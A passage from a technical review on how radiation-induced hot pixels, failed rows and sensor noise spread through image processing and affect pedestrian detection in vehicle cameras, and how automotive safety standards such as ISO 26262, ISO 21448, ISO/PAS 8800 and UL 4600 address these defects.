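The first step is demosaicing, and its simplest method, bilinear interpolation, fills in a missing colour with the average of the nearest pixels that measured it. The pixels directly above, below and beside the defect each have two red neighbours, one of which is the defect, so their red values rise by 34 electrons. The four diagonal pixels each have four red neighbours, so theirs rise by 17. The hot pixel keeps its own error. As Meneses points out, the total error is then four times the original, here 272 electrons instead of 68, and the dot becomes a reddish patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

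A defect under a green filter does less harm than one under a red or blue filter, because the sensor has twice as many green pixels as red or blue ones and each missing green value is the average of four green neighbours. The defect passes a quarter of its error to each of four neighbouring pixels, so the total error only doubles.

Meneses also tested two more elaborate methods on a red hot pixel:

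| Demosaicing method | Area altered | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 3 by 3 pixels | Red, fading outwards |
| Median | The defect and 4 neighbours | White or pinkish, and brighter |
| Kimmel | 6 by 6 pixels | Fainter red over a wider area |

The median method assumes that colour changes little between neighbours. It removes the odd colour by raising green and blue to match the false red, which leaves a white dot. The Kimmel method detects edges and avoids averaging across them, then adjusts the colours in several rounds, and each round spreads the error further. It alters 36 pixels, more than a fifth of the 160 that the nearer pedestrian covers.

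Sharpening, the next step, exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple filter calculates each pixel's difference from the average of the surrounding 3-by-3 block and adds it to the pixel. Applied to the bilinear patch, it raises the error at the centre from 68 to 106 electrons and the error in the pixels beside it from 34 to 45. It also darkens a ring around the patch by up to 8 electrons, which spreads the error to 5 by 5 pixels and makes some of the clothing read 12 electrons instead of 20.

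JPEG compression divides an image into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each tile as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A sharp dot contains all the patterns, so rounding leaves ripples across the whole tile. In Meneses's test on a plain green background, light compression barely changed the bilinear patch, but medium compression spread it over four tiles, or 256 pixels.

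That is close to the worst case for the brightness tiles. A 3-by-3 patch placed at random touches four tiles only 6% of the time and falls within one tile 56% of the time. However, JPEG often stores colour at half resolution, in which case a colour tile spans 16 by 16 pixels. A detector that receives uncompressed frames avoids this step.

### Two defects close together

When two hot red pixels have one column between them, the healthy pixels in that column take red values from both. The pixel midway between the defects averages two wrong values, so it gets the full error. The two patches merge into a bar 5 pixels wide and 3 high.

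Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, warn that demosaicing and compression can spread two defects in the same 5-by-5 block over 16 by 16 pixels. In Meneses's test, a single hot pixel also altered that many pixels (256), while a pair altered only 192 at the same compression. The area depends mainly on where the patches fall relative to the tile boundaries. The pair had a stronger effect on color, with red values on the green background, which should contain no red, ranging over 191 of the 256 possible levels, compared with 29 for the single defect.

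**The chance of a close pair.** Divide a sensor of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels into m = 331,776 tiles of 5 by 5 and place n defects at random. Asking whether two of them share a tile is like asking whether two people in a room share a birthday. There are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, and each has a chance of 1/m of sharing a tile. Treating the pairs as independent gives:

P = 1 − exp(−n(n−1)/(2m))

For an even chance, n(n−1) must equal 2m × ln 2, which is about 460,000. This gives an n of about 680, or one defect for every 12,000 pixels.

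This calculation misses close pairs that straddle a tile boundary. Two defects fit in some 5-by-5 block if they are at most 4 pixels apart in each direction, so the second defect can be in any of 80 positions around the first. Each pair therefore has an 80 in 8,294,400 chance of fitting in a block, and only about 380 defects are needed for an even chance that at least one pair does.

Meneses first used the birthday formula to estimate the chance that two defects lie close together, then simulated 10,000 cameras for each setting. For a 10-megapixel sensor, the formula gives 1% with 90 defects and 20% with 423, while the simulation gave 4.5% and 66%. The simulation probably counted defects up to 5 pixels apart in each direction, which gives 4.7% and 66%. Counting only the nearest 80 positions around each defect would give 3.2% and 51%. By the wider definition, the 8-megapixel sensor reaches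 an even chance at about 310 defects.

The table applies the 80-position rule to the hot pixel estimates from the previous section, for 15 years of use at ISO 3200.

| Sensor and use | Hot pixels | Expected close pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 megapixels, road | 27 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 8.3 megapixels, road | 250 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1.3 megapixels, aircraft | 940 | 27 | Almost certain |
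| 8.3 megapixels, aircraft | 8,700 | 365 | Almost certain |

Most cars would therefore never have a close pair, while an aircraft camera could have dozens or hundreds. The real numbers may be higher, because defects may not be completely random. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chapman's group in which two defects occurred within a 3-by-3 block more often than the birthday formula predicts.

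The same group's estimates of how soon a close pair of hot pixels appears are less reliable. According to *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* (2022), a 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has a 4.5% chance of a close pair, and a sensor with 4-micrometre pixels collects that many hot pixels in 1.4 years at ISO 6400 or 3.2 years at ISO 3200. In these figures, halving the gain more than doubles the wait. But under the group's law, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the gain, so the wait should lengthen by only about 40%. The constants in the previous section give waits of about 3.9 years at ISO 6400 and 5.6 years at ISO 3200.

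Meneses added two red hot pixels to photographs, and five volunteers who were asked to find them did so in seconds. The test was easy, because all five already knew about hot pixels and every picture contained a pair. The result is also weak evidence about neural networks, which may ignore a dot that people notice or react to one that they overlook.

### Finding and correcting defects

A defect spreads this way only if the camera doesn't correct it before demosaicing. If the camera does, an isolated defect has almost no effect. The pedestrian covers 159 usable pixels instead of 160, which lowers the ideal observer's result by 0.03 standard deviations.

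An uncorrected defect can matter much more, especially in a hot camera. At 60 °C, the average damaged pixel adds roughly 1,000 electrons. An observer that sums the brightness of 160 background pixels has a random error of about 65 electrons, so one such defect would look like a strong signal on empty road. A neural network also responds to shape, so a single dot is less likely to cause a false detection.

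**Factory maps.** Manufacturers store a map of defective pixels in permanent memory on the sensor chip, so that the ISP can replace those pixels in every frame (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, *FixPix*, 2023). The map misses later damage and can miss pixels that blink.

**Detection within one frame.** While in use, the camera can instead compare each pixel with its neighbours. Sarkar and colleagues describe a commercial method that treats a pixel as defective if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. In a plain, noisy area, all nine pixels are equally likely to have the highest or lowest value, so this rule alone would replace about 22% of healthy pixels. It can also miss one of two neighbouring hot pixels, because only one of them can be the brightest.

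Other methods set a threshold above and below the neighbours' values, but no threshold suits every case. In the dim clothing, random noise has a standard deviation of 5.3 electrons. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would miss a defect that adds 20 electrons and doubles the signal. A lower threshold would correct this defect but would also replace more healthy pixels.

Correcting defective pixels can also remove small real objects from the image. With 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, one pixel covers 16 cm at a distance of 200 metres. A motorcycle's tail lamp 10 cm wide is smaller than that, so a rule that compares each pixel with its neighbours can flag it as a hot pixel. If the ISP then removes it, the network loses what may be the only visible sign of the motorcycle. Lens blur helps to distinguish the two because it spreads the lamp's light over several pixels, whereas a hot pixel's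 extra charge stays in one until demosaicing. A sharper lens or larger pixels reduce this difference.

**Detection over many frames.** A lamp usually moves across the image as the car drives, but a defect stays in the same pixel. Some methods therefore mark unusually bright pixels as suspects and classify them as defective only if their values stay the same for long enough. This keeps most distant lights from being mistaken for defects, although a lamp in front of a parked car still could be. These methods also miss blinking pixels, whose values change. A method that looked for repeated jumps instead would probably need a long record, since Antonsanti and colleagues used almost three hours of images to search for blinking pixels. According to Sarkar and colleagues, storing such records takes a lot of memory.

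Once the ISP has a defect's position, it usually estimates the missing value from nearby healthy pixels of the same colour, by copying the nearest one or taking the mean or median of several. This works well on plain clothing or road, but it blurs edges and can erase a detail one pixel wide.

Defects that are close together also make interpolation less accurate. The nearest red pixels are two columns or two rows away, so a second defect in the same 5-by-5 block may be one of the pixels that the ISP averages. If it averages four neighbours and one reads 68 electrons too high, the estimate for the dark clothing is 37 instead of 20. Using the median would remove the effect of a single bad neighbour but not of a large cluster. Meneses argues that manufacturers rely on simple interpolation because they assume that defects are far apart. This assumption is usually correct for a car camera but wrong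 for an aircraft camera.

### Learned correction

Sarkar and colleagues trained neural networks to detect defective pixels and to correct them. The detection network labels every pixel in a raw image as good or bad. Because one image may not give enough evidence, they averaged the network's probability for each pixel over several images, which requires storing only one running total per pixel rather than every frame. They suggest running detection periodically, such as when the camera starts up, and correcting the known defects in every frame.

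Tests of the method used 110 pairs of images from a Samsung phone and 777 photographs from a Canon camera, with defects placed at random and kept in the same positions across images. When 0.01% of pixels were defective, the lowest rate tested, and their values were 70% away from the true ones, the network found 99.6% of the defects in a single Canon image, and 99.4% of the pixels it flagged were defective. At those rates, on an 8.3-megapixel sensor with about 830 defects, the network would miss about 3 defects and flag about 5 healthy pixels.

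On the smaller Samsung set, the network found only 85% of the defects in a single image, which would leave about 125 uncorrected. Averaging over nine images improved detection by about 20%. Defects closer to the true pixel value were harder to find, so the high detection rates apply to obvious defects, not to those that add a few electrons to a dark scene.

For isolated defects, a very small second network estimates the missing value from the surrounding 5-by-5 block. Its squared error was about one-fourteenth that of mean or median interpolation. With 20% of the pixels defective, the advantage was smaller. The squared error was about one-third of that in published results for those methods, a difference of 4.85 decibels.

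Clusters need a different approach, because the nearby pixels are also wrong. Sarkar and colleagues, who say that commercial ISPs aren't equipped to detect or correct clusters, trained a third network to reconstruct the whole image from its wider context. They report an "average pixel error" of 1.55% for Canon images in which 70% of the pixels were defective. This figure is the squared error divided by the squared signal, so the typical error is its square root, or about 12%. For a 5-by-5 cluster whose position the network was given, they report 0.4%, which means a typical error of about 6%.

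These errors are small enough for a pleasing photograph, but they are averages over many scenes. A cluster of 5 by 5 defective pixels could hide a distant pedestrian's head. The network would then fill the gap with whatever usually fits the surroundings, which might be more of the hedge behind the pedestrian.

The tested defect rates are also higher than a car camera's. The lowest, 0.01%, is more than three times the 0.003% expected after 15 years on the road, and 70% is far more than natural radiation would cause on the ground. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test blinking pixels. They also didn't run an object detector on the corrected images, so *FixPix* shows that learned correction can restore pixel values but not that it prevents missed pedestrians.

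### Defects added to driving images

Ceccarelli and Secci did run detectors on damaged images. They took street scenes from KITTI and added 130 variations of camera failure, including six kinds of dead pixels:

- a single black pixel
- 50, 200 or 500 black pixels scattered at random
- one black vertical line through the centre
- two horizontal black lines and one vertical one

The researchers ran six published detectors on the resulting images, four that use one camera and two that use a stereo pair, and measured average precision for cars. Developers had trained most of the detectors on images that were only flipped, cropped or resized, so the training did not cover defects. The researchers expect a single random dead pixel to do little harm and a larger number to have more effect.

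This is a sensible way to compare many camera failures, but it simulates radiation damage imperfectly. Radiation mostly makes pixels too bright rather than black. Ceccarelli and Secci also altered the finished images, so each defect stayed in one pixel instead of spreading during demosaicing. Meneses criticises this practice because it makes defects seem less harmful than they are. KITTI's street scenes were also recorded in daylight, when hot pixels are least visible.

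Random defects are also difficult to evaluate because they rarely fall on the object that matters. With 250 hot pixels on an 8.3-megapixel sensor, the chance that at least one touches a given 8-by-20-pixel pedestrian is about 0.7%, including the spread from bilinear demosaicing. Average precision over a whole image set will therefore hardly change, even if a defect in the wrong place always hides a person. Testing that case requires deliberately placing the defect on the person.

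Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, did this for a different kind of defect, dust on the image sensor. The researchers, some of whom work for the car-parts maker Valeo, wanted to know how much dust a factory can tolerate. They simulated the dust's shadows as round, soft-edged dark spots, 5 to 50 pixels across, that reduced brightness by 10% to 90% at the centre. They trained the detector YOLOv5m on clean driving images and tested it on images with the spots added.

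In the harshest test, every object had a spot on it. Spots up to 10 pixels across made no noticeable difference. In the worst case, the share of missed objects rose by 12.8 percentage points, which for cars would mean missing about 43 in 100 instead of 31. For the largest objects, those covering at least 2,947 pixels, the share rose by no more than 1 point.

When the researchers scattered the dust spots at random, the share of missed objects rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. It is unclear how much dust they used, because in their worked example they describe 9,216 of 921,600 pixels as 0.01%, when it is 1%.

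A spot 10 pixels wide covers about 80 pixels, many more than the patch from one hot pixel after bilinear demosaicing, so the result is mildly reassuring about isolated defects. But a soft shadow removes some light from an object, while a hot pixel adds a sharp, coloured point to a dark scene, and a network's response to one doesn't predict its response to the other. The detector also missed 51% of the people in the clean images, so it is a poor stand-in for a production system. The researchers expect commercial detectors to cope better with small defects.

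### Clusters, failed lines and deliberately chosen pixels

Results for scattered defects don't apply to clusters. Gallon and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Airbus, cite an observation by engineers on NASA's asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx that more than three broken pixels close together can cause objects on the surface to be falsely identified. OSIRIS-REx and the Saturn probe Cassini both had many broken pixels in their cameras, but in-flight calibration kept these from becoming a critical problem.

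A whole row usually turns black or white because a component that selects it or reads it out has failed. One lost row removes only 5% of the 20-pixel-high pedestrian's pixels, but the line cuts through the outline and everything else at that height. The ISP can fill the gap from the rows above and below, which works for most of a person but not for a thin horizontal bar. A white line is easy to recognise automatically, while a black one may be almost invisible at night.

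Gallon and colleagues created 5,000 simulated images of the comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko, each with about a million pixels, to help engineers train networks that recognise such faults. The simulated faults include dust, stray light, darkened corners, blur and two kinds of sensor damage, broken pixels and broken lines. Images with broken pixels have between 10 and 150 of them, with random brightness, and images with broken lines have between one and five. Each image comes with masks that mark which pixels each fault affects.

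The simulation spreads each broken pixel's error to its neighbours, as demosaicing would, which makes it more realistic in that respect than adding black dots to finished images. It also distinguishes between sensor types. In a CCD, a broken pixel can leave a faint line behind it during readout.

The defect counts are less realistic. The researchers chose them to give a network enough examples and did not calculate them from a radiation dose, because the mission's length was still undecided. Even 150 broken pixels are only 0.014% of the image. In Antonsanti and colleagues' proton test, the lowest dose made 0.6% of pixels blink. That would be more than 6,000 pixels in an image of this size, though many would be too faint to notice.

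The images also don't form a sequence, so a network trained on them has to recognise a broken pixel from a single frame. It can't use the best clue, which is that the defect stays in place while the comet moves. Gallon and colleagues did not train or test any network on the dataset. It could be used in an experiment on how defects affect navigation, but it provides no evidence of this yet.

**Deliberately chosen pixels.** Ceccarelli and Secci note that changing one pixel on purpose may mislead a network even when a random dead pixel wouldn't. The score formula from the section on noise helps to explain the difference. In the earlier example, the detection margin is 2 and the sensitivity norm is 10. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel has a sensitivity of 0.1, so changing a random one from black to white moves the score by only 0.1. Some random changes raise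 the score and others lower it, so it takes about 400 of them for the typical total to reach 2.

An attacker who knows which way each pixel moves the score needs to change only 20 pixels. If a few pixels are much more sensitive than the rest, one or two may be enough. The formula isn't accurate for such large changes, but the gap between 400 and 20 shows why successful attacks don't mean that ordinary hot pixels are dangerous. Similarly, a detector that tolerates 500 random defects may still fail when someone chooses the pixels.

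### Tests with an irradiated camera

Exposing a real camera to radiation avoids the guesswork of simulating defects. Engineers exposed a nuclear inspection robot's camera to dose rates of up to 3 gray per minute and judged its images usable for surveillance but unreliable for visual odometry, which estimates a robot's own movement by tracking small details from one frame to the next. Bright spots from individual particles can be mistaken for such details and then vanish in the next frame, while a person watching the video can ignore them, which would explain the difference.

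The dose rate is extremely high. At 3 gray (300 rad) per minute, a camera would reach 90 krad, the highest dose in Antonsanti and colleagues' proton test, in 5 hours. Also, the judgement about surveillance concerns human viewers and doesn't establish that an object detector could use the same images.

Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues (2021) also tested an event camera in a neutron beam at Los Alamos (*Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor*). Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes, so the camera doesn't take frames. The neutrons caused bursts of false signals that coincided with the beam's pulses, and the sensor recovered quickly between them. This is encouraging for short disturbances, but a car's camera takes ordinary frames, and its main long-term problem is permanent damage.

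Radiation also corrupts the processors that run neural networks. Tests of that effect introduce errors into a network's calculations, not its input, so they don't show how the network would respond to a damaged sensor.

None of the studies described here links a realistic set of end-of-life defects to a detector's errors. Such a test would need to add hot and blinking pixels to raw night images before demosaicing, in the numbers and strengths expected after years of service, and keep the camera's own defect correction switched on. Ceccarelli and Secci couldn't give credible risk ratings for any of their camera failures because they had no reference data. The growth law provides a rough estimate of how many hot pixels to expect, but nobody can yet say from these studies how many more pedestrians a ten-year-old camera would miss than a new one.

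## What road-vehicle safety standards require

A carmaker that wants to know how an ageing camera affects detection has to run its own tests, and four safety standards could require it to do so. ISO 26262 covers electronics that fail, ISO 21448 covers electronics that work but aren't good enough for the situation, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. These standards are not laws in themselves. In a report on an automated highway driving system, NHTSA describes ISO 26262 as a voluntary industry standard.

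ISO sells the full texts of its standards, so the findings below rest on the free parts (scopes, contents lists and some opening clauses) and on published summaries of some requirements by engineers with access to the full texts. These sources don't include the clause on sensors in ISO 26262 or the body of ISO 21448. For UL 4600, the findings rest on the standard's general design, not on its individual clauses.

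### ISO 26262: electronics that fail

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause part of a vehicle's systems to fail (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). This includes a failed row of pixels, but not shot noise or read noise within the limits in the sensor's data sheet.

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018), ISO's guidance on semiconductors, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the electronics work when nothing is broken. It also excludes hazards from radiation, electric shock, fire and smoke, unless a malfunction causes them. The radiation exclusion appears to concern radiation that harms people, so it wouldn't exempt a sensor that cosmic rays have damaged.

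The effort that ISO 26262 requires depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The maker rates the severity of the possible injury (S0 to S3), how often the driving situation occurs (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent harm (C0 to C3), then looks up the combination in a table to find the level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this table.

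Suppose a failed row hides a pedestrian at night. The injury could be fatal (S3), and night driving is common (E4). If an attentive driver could easily brake (C1), the result is ASIL B, the level Abbaspour and colleagues give for failures of front- and rear-view cameras. In a driverless car (C3), the same failure is ASIL D. Combinations too mild for ASIL A are rated QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

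The maker then estimates what share of failures its safety checks will catch. In Part 11's method, if 80% of row failures leave the row stuck at one value, and a check catches 95% of stuck rows but no other failures, the coverage is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. *Why automotive safety starts with component design*, published by the vehicle-sensing conference company AutoSens, describes a failure such a check would miss. The sensor reads out data row by row, and a fault can duplicate rows. The picture looks normal at first glance, but the duplicated rows may hide an object.

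Part 11 of ISO 26262 contains possible interpretations, and the binding requirements are in other parts of the standard. Part 11's clause on sensors and transducers is about a dozen pages long and includes failure modes and safety measures. According to the trade site Passive Components, this clause was the standard's first detailed treatment of sensors, and it covers microelectromechanical sensors, such as accelerometers. The headings in Part 11's contents list don't mention image sensors.

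Sensor makers have applied the standard to image sensors. A paper by onsemi lists cosmic radiation among the causes of chip faults but focuses on detecting the faults. In a German trade article, onsemi describes a very conservative approach that counts any difference from a fault-free sensor's output as an unsafe fault, so even one bad pixel could be a failure.

That approach would not work for hot pixels. Under the growth law described earlier, an 8.3-megapixel sensor gains about 87 of them in 15 years at ISO 400. If the car is driven 500 hours a year, that is one every 86 hours of driving. For ASIL B, ISO 26262 recommends a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 10 million hours for the whole safety function. If every hot pixel counted as dangerous, the camera's failure rate alone would be more than 100,000 times the target.

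The maker therefore has to argue that nearly all hot pixels are harmless. This is reasonable for each pixel alone, but it doesn't show what happens to the detector after several hundred have accumulated. ISO 26262 considers combinations of faults, but a maker may treat combinations of three or more as safe unless its own safety concept shows that they matter. The standard also has little on gradual wear. UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a Chinese-language article by the US safety-testing company, notes that the 2018 edition doesn't explicitly discuss predictive maintenance, which detects degrading faults and estimates a part's remaining life.

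### ISO 21448: electronics that aren't good enough

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call SOTIF, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which include inadequate performance by electronic components. A working camera that can't separate a black sweatshirt from a dark road because of shot noise or read noise fits this description. The unlit road would be the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into a hazard. The standard's contents list includes a clause on insufficiencies and triggering conditions related to sensors and actuators, but neither the list nor the scope mentions noise.

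Once the maker has identified such a hazard, it rates severity and controllability as in ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that if both are above zero, the maker has to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. One common criterion is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To derive a limit on sensor noise from such a figure, the maker has to work backwards from events per kilometre to missed detections, and then to the noise that causes them.

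ISO 21448 also covers activities after the car goes on sale, and its contents list includes a clause on what to observe in service and how to resolve problems. This makes it the most natural standard for addressing a slow growth in the number of hot pixels. However, a maker that classifies hot pixels as hardware faults could leave them out. The preliminary version, ISO (2019), explicitly excluded faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO withdrew that version in 2022, when the full standard appeared, but the full standard's scope is still limited to insufficiencies.

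### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600: AI and driverless vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on processes or products. The document focuses instead on how to argue, with evidence, that a particular AI system is safe. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under the two older standards.

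The scope published by ISO includes random hardware errors of "AI elements" and gives the trained model and the AI system as examples, but not the camera. An annex covers where ISO 26262 is inadequate for machine learning. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex's headings cover the parts of ISO 26262 on system and software development but not the part on hardware. The published annex may differ, since the introduction changed from listing specific parts of ISO 26262 in the draft to referring to the whole series in the final version.

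Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the requirements. Several of them could apply to a noisy or damaged sensor:

- The maker must trace each refined AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance.
- If the AI meets its requirements for only part of the range of possible inputs, the maker must report this to the team responsible for the whole system.
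- To argue that random hardware faults don't create unreasonable risk, the maker must meet ISO 26262.

A network that fails above a certain noise level meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, so the second of these would require the AI team to report that level if the team knew it. ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on collecting data from cars in service and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and these could cover a camera that deteriorates.

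UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also lists topics for the argument to address. The maker sets and justifies its own performance limits. An independent assessor can therefore challenge a safety case that omits camera ageing, but these general features don't show whether the standard's text requires the maker to cover it.

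In the table, "covered by a general clause" means a broad requirement applies to the effect without mentioning it. "Not found" means the material described above contains no applicable wording, though the full standard may.

| Standard | Shot noise | Read noise of a working sensor | Failed row | Slowly growing hot pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, with Part 11 | Not found | Not found | Covered by a general clause | Covered by a general clause, as individual faults |
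| ISO 21448 | Covered by a general clause | Covered by a general clause | Not found | Covered by a general clause |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covered by a general clause | Covered by a general clause | Covered by a general clause, through ISO 26262 | Covered by a general clause |
| UL 4600 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

None of the entries is "named explicitly". The clause on sensor failure modes in Part 11 is the most likely to change that, because it might list failed rows.

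### BSI's stop-sign detector

The Hawkins document is also a worked example. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published it to show how a maker could apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that finds traffic signs. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, notes that the example doesn't address every requirement.

The example starts with the number of stop signs that a car may safely miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses this number and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. He also limits false detections and requires the network to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. He combines all three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the network must reach in all listed conditions.

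Whether 95% is safe enough depends on which frames the network gets wrong. A network could meet that figure by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but always missing the same one. This matters at night, when misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

Hawkins addresses sensor noise and damage in a preprocessing step, before images reach the network. This step may remove noise, and it might reject images because of low light, high noise, or detectable damage to the camera or sensor, such as dead pixels. The vehicle could then enter a safe state. Hawkins gives no limits for any of these conditions.

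Noise and dead pixels would need different limits, because noise falls when the car reaches a lit street but dead pixels are permanent. Under a strict limit on dead pixels, a camera that exceeds it will reject every frame until it is repaired. A lenient limit will let damaged images reach a network that may not have been tested on them. It is also unclear whether a rejected frame counts as a miss under the 95% requirement.

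The listed conditions are rain and fog at four levels each, glare from several angles, three levels of ambient light, obscuration and damage. Damage appears under "environment", so it probably refers to the sign and not the camera. The list omits sensor noise, gain, temperature and defect count. It covers some of the problem indirectly because it includes dark conditions, and real night images contain noise. Testing against it wouldn't show how a network that passes with a cool, new camera performs with a hot or old one.

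Hawkins describes the list as simplified, but it already allows 1,728 combinations, and the example requires images for each viable one. Adding four sensor properties with three levels each would raise the total to about 140,000 combinations, and a maker would have to choose which ones to test.

The example requires training images representative of the car's own camera, but the roughly 52,000 it uses come from a different camera. Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras have "comparable" performance characteristics and the images have the same resolution. He doesn't specify which characteristics to compare, and the choice could make a large difference at night.

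Suppose one camera has read noise of 2 electrons, like the sensor in the pedestrian example, and another has 30, like EMVA's simulated camera. With the same dark charge, their signal-to-noise ratios at a signal of 10,000 electrons are 100 and 96, so they look almost identical in daylight. At 20 electrons, the ratios are 3.8 and 0.7, a difference that a comparison made only in good light would miss.

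Finally, the example assumes that someone else deals with random hardware failures and other faults in the "execution platform". That term normally means the computer that runs the network, so it is unclear who is responsible for the image sensor. The example is only an illustration, so these gaps don't show that ISO/PAS 8800 permits a maker to ignore the sensor. But a team that used the example as a template could complete every step without measuring the camera's noise.

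### Are general clauses enough?

Supporters of general clauses can argue that a fixed noise limit would make little engineering sense because the amount of noise a detector can tolerate depends on the lens, the image processing, the network's training, the car's speed and the other sensors. A limit strict enough for a car that relies on one camera would be stricter than necessary for a car that also has lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Suppliers could also treat meeting the limit in the laboratory as a substitute for analysis and never test the detector.

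General clauses also cover causes that the standard's writers did not foresee, provided that the maker looks for them. There is evidence that ordinary methods can find sensor defects. Ceccarelli and Secci applied failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique in which engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. Together with a literature review, this analysis identified dead pixels and banding as failures of the image sensor. If a carmaker's analysis missed them, an assessor could reasonably ask why.

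The opposing argument is that a company's hardware and AI teams can both finish their work without anyone checking whether the network copes with the noise that the sensor's data sheet allows. The hardware team can show that its sensor meets the data sheet and its failure targets, and the AI team can show that its network performs well on the test images. No one may make that check because neither team sets a numerical limit that the other must meet.

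Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, wrote sample requirements for a system that checks whether a car is on a suitable road. The system must lose less than 1% accuracy under satellite-positioning errors of up to 5 metres, "moderate camera noise" and light to moderate bad weather. The camera noise has no value, so a tester can't reproduce it as they could the positioning error. Elsewhere, they did set a number for another camera property, limiting geometric calibration error to 2 pixels.

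Test data tends to have the same gap. Possenti and colleagues report that public datasets for difficult driving conditions focus on weather and underrepresent internal hardware faults. They released software with 94 routines for adding faults to sensor data, 41 of them for cameras, at four levels of severity. A carmaker could use it to include such faults in its tests. However, the routines imitate symptoms in the data, so a severity level doesn't by itself correspond to a number of electrons or years of service.

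A numerical requirement could differ from car to car. The AutoSens conference talk *The use of incremental SNR (iSNR) as criteria for the SOTIF* proposes specifying a front camera by its incremental signal-to-noise ratio over its full brightness range. The aim is to predict from tests of the camera alone whether it will still meet the ISO 21448 specification once installed.

Incremental SNR measures how well the camera registers a small change in light, so a tone curve can't inflate it. For the pixel with 20 electrons and an SNR of 3.8, a square-root curve would raise the ordinary ratio of output to noise to 7.6 without adding information, but the incremental ratio would stay at 3.8. IEEE 2020-2024 already gives carmakers standard ways to measure camera noise, so agreeing on a metric is easier than agreeing on the limit.

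### Two tests of the dispute

Possenti and colleagues assign hardware faults, including ageing, to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. On that basis, hot pixels, which accumulate over time, belong to the hardware team, which can show that each one is harmless because the image processor corrects it. The AI team takes responsibility for problems with darkness and weather, and tests with new cameras. Nobody examines how several hundred partly corrected hot pixels affect a dark image. Possenti and colleagues have a "synergistic" category for faults that interact, but a maker has to decide to use it.

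Part 11 describes a process that could prevent this. A chip supplier that doesn't know which car will use its product designs it around written assumptions, which the carmaker must verify. In one of Part 11's examples, a memory-chip supplier assumes that software will handle reports of corrected errors, but the carmaker leaves this software out to improve performance. An image-sensor supplier might similarly assume that the carmaker will keep the map of defective pixels up to date, while the carmaker ships the car with only the factory map. Verification would catch the mismatch, but only if the supplier had written the assumption down.

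General clauses therefore oblige a maker to deal with accumulating hot pixels once someone has recognised them as a cause of poor performance, but they do little to ensure that someone does. A limit on defects at the end of the camera's life would force the hardware and AI teams to discuss the problem, because the hardware team would have to predict the number of defects and the AI team would have to test with that number. The limit would be more useful in the supplier's contract than in the standard, because there it could be set to suit the detector.

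Abbaspour and colleagues warn that some engineers treat a QM rating as proof that a component can't cause a hazard. Their example is a car that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there, the car could leave its lane and hit something. Under ISO 26262, they rate this as severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM. They also classify it as not safety-relevant because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability require an assessment of the remaining risk.

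Their example shows that the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same event, but not that the risk is unacceptable, which they assume for the sake of discussion. In the table they reproduce, even a potentially fatal event gets QM if it is rare enough and the driver can usually prevent it, so QM doesn't mean that the possible injury is minor.

A QM rating exempts a camera in such a system from ISO 26262's hardware targets, so engineers may never calculate how often a row of pixels will fail. ISO 21448 still applies to noise, which supports the view that its general clauses suffice. But engineers who think that QM ends the safety analysis won't consult those clauses, so adding a numerical noise limit to the same standard wouldn't help them. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a full ISO 21448 assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its rating, which addresses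 this problem more directly than a noise limit would.

### Approval rules, investigations and revisions in late 2026

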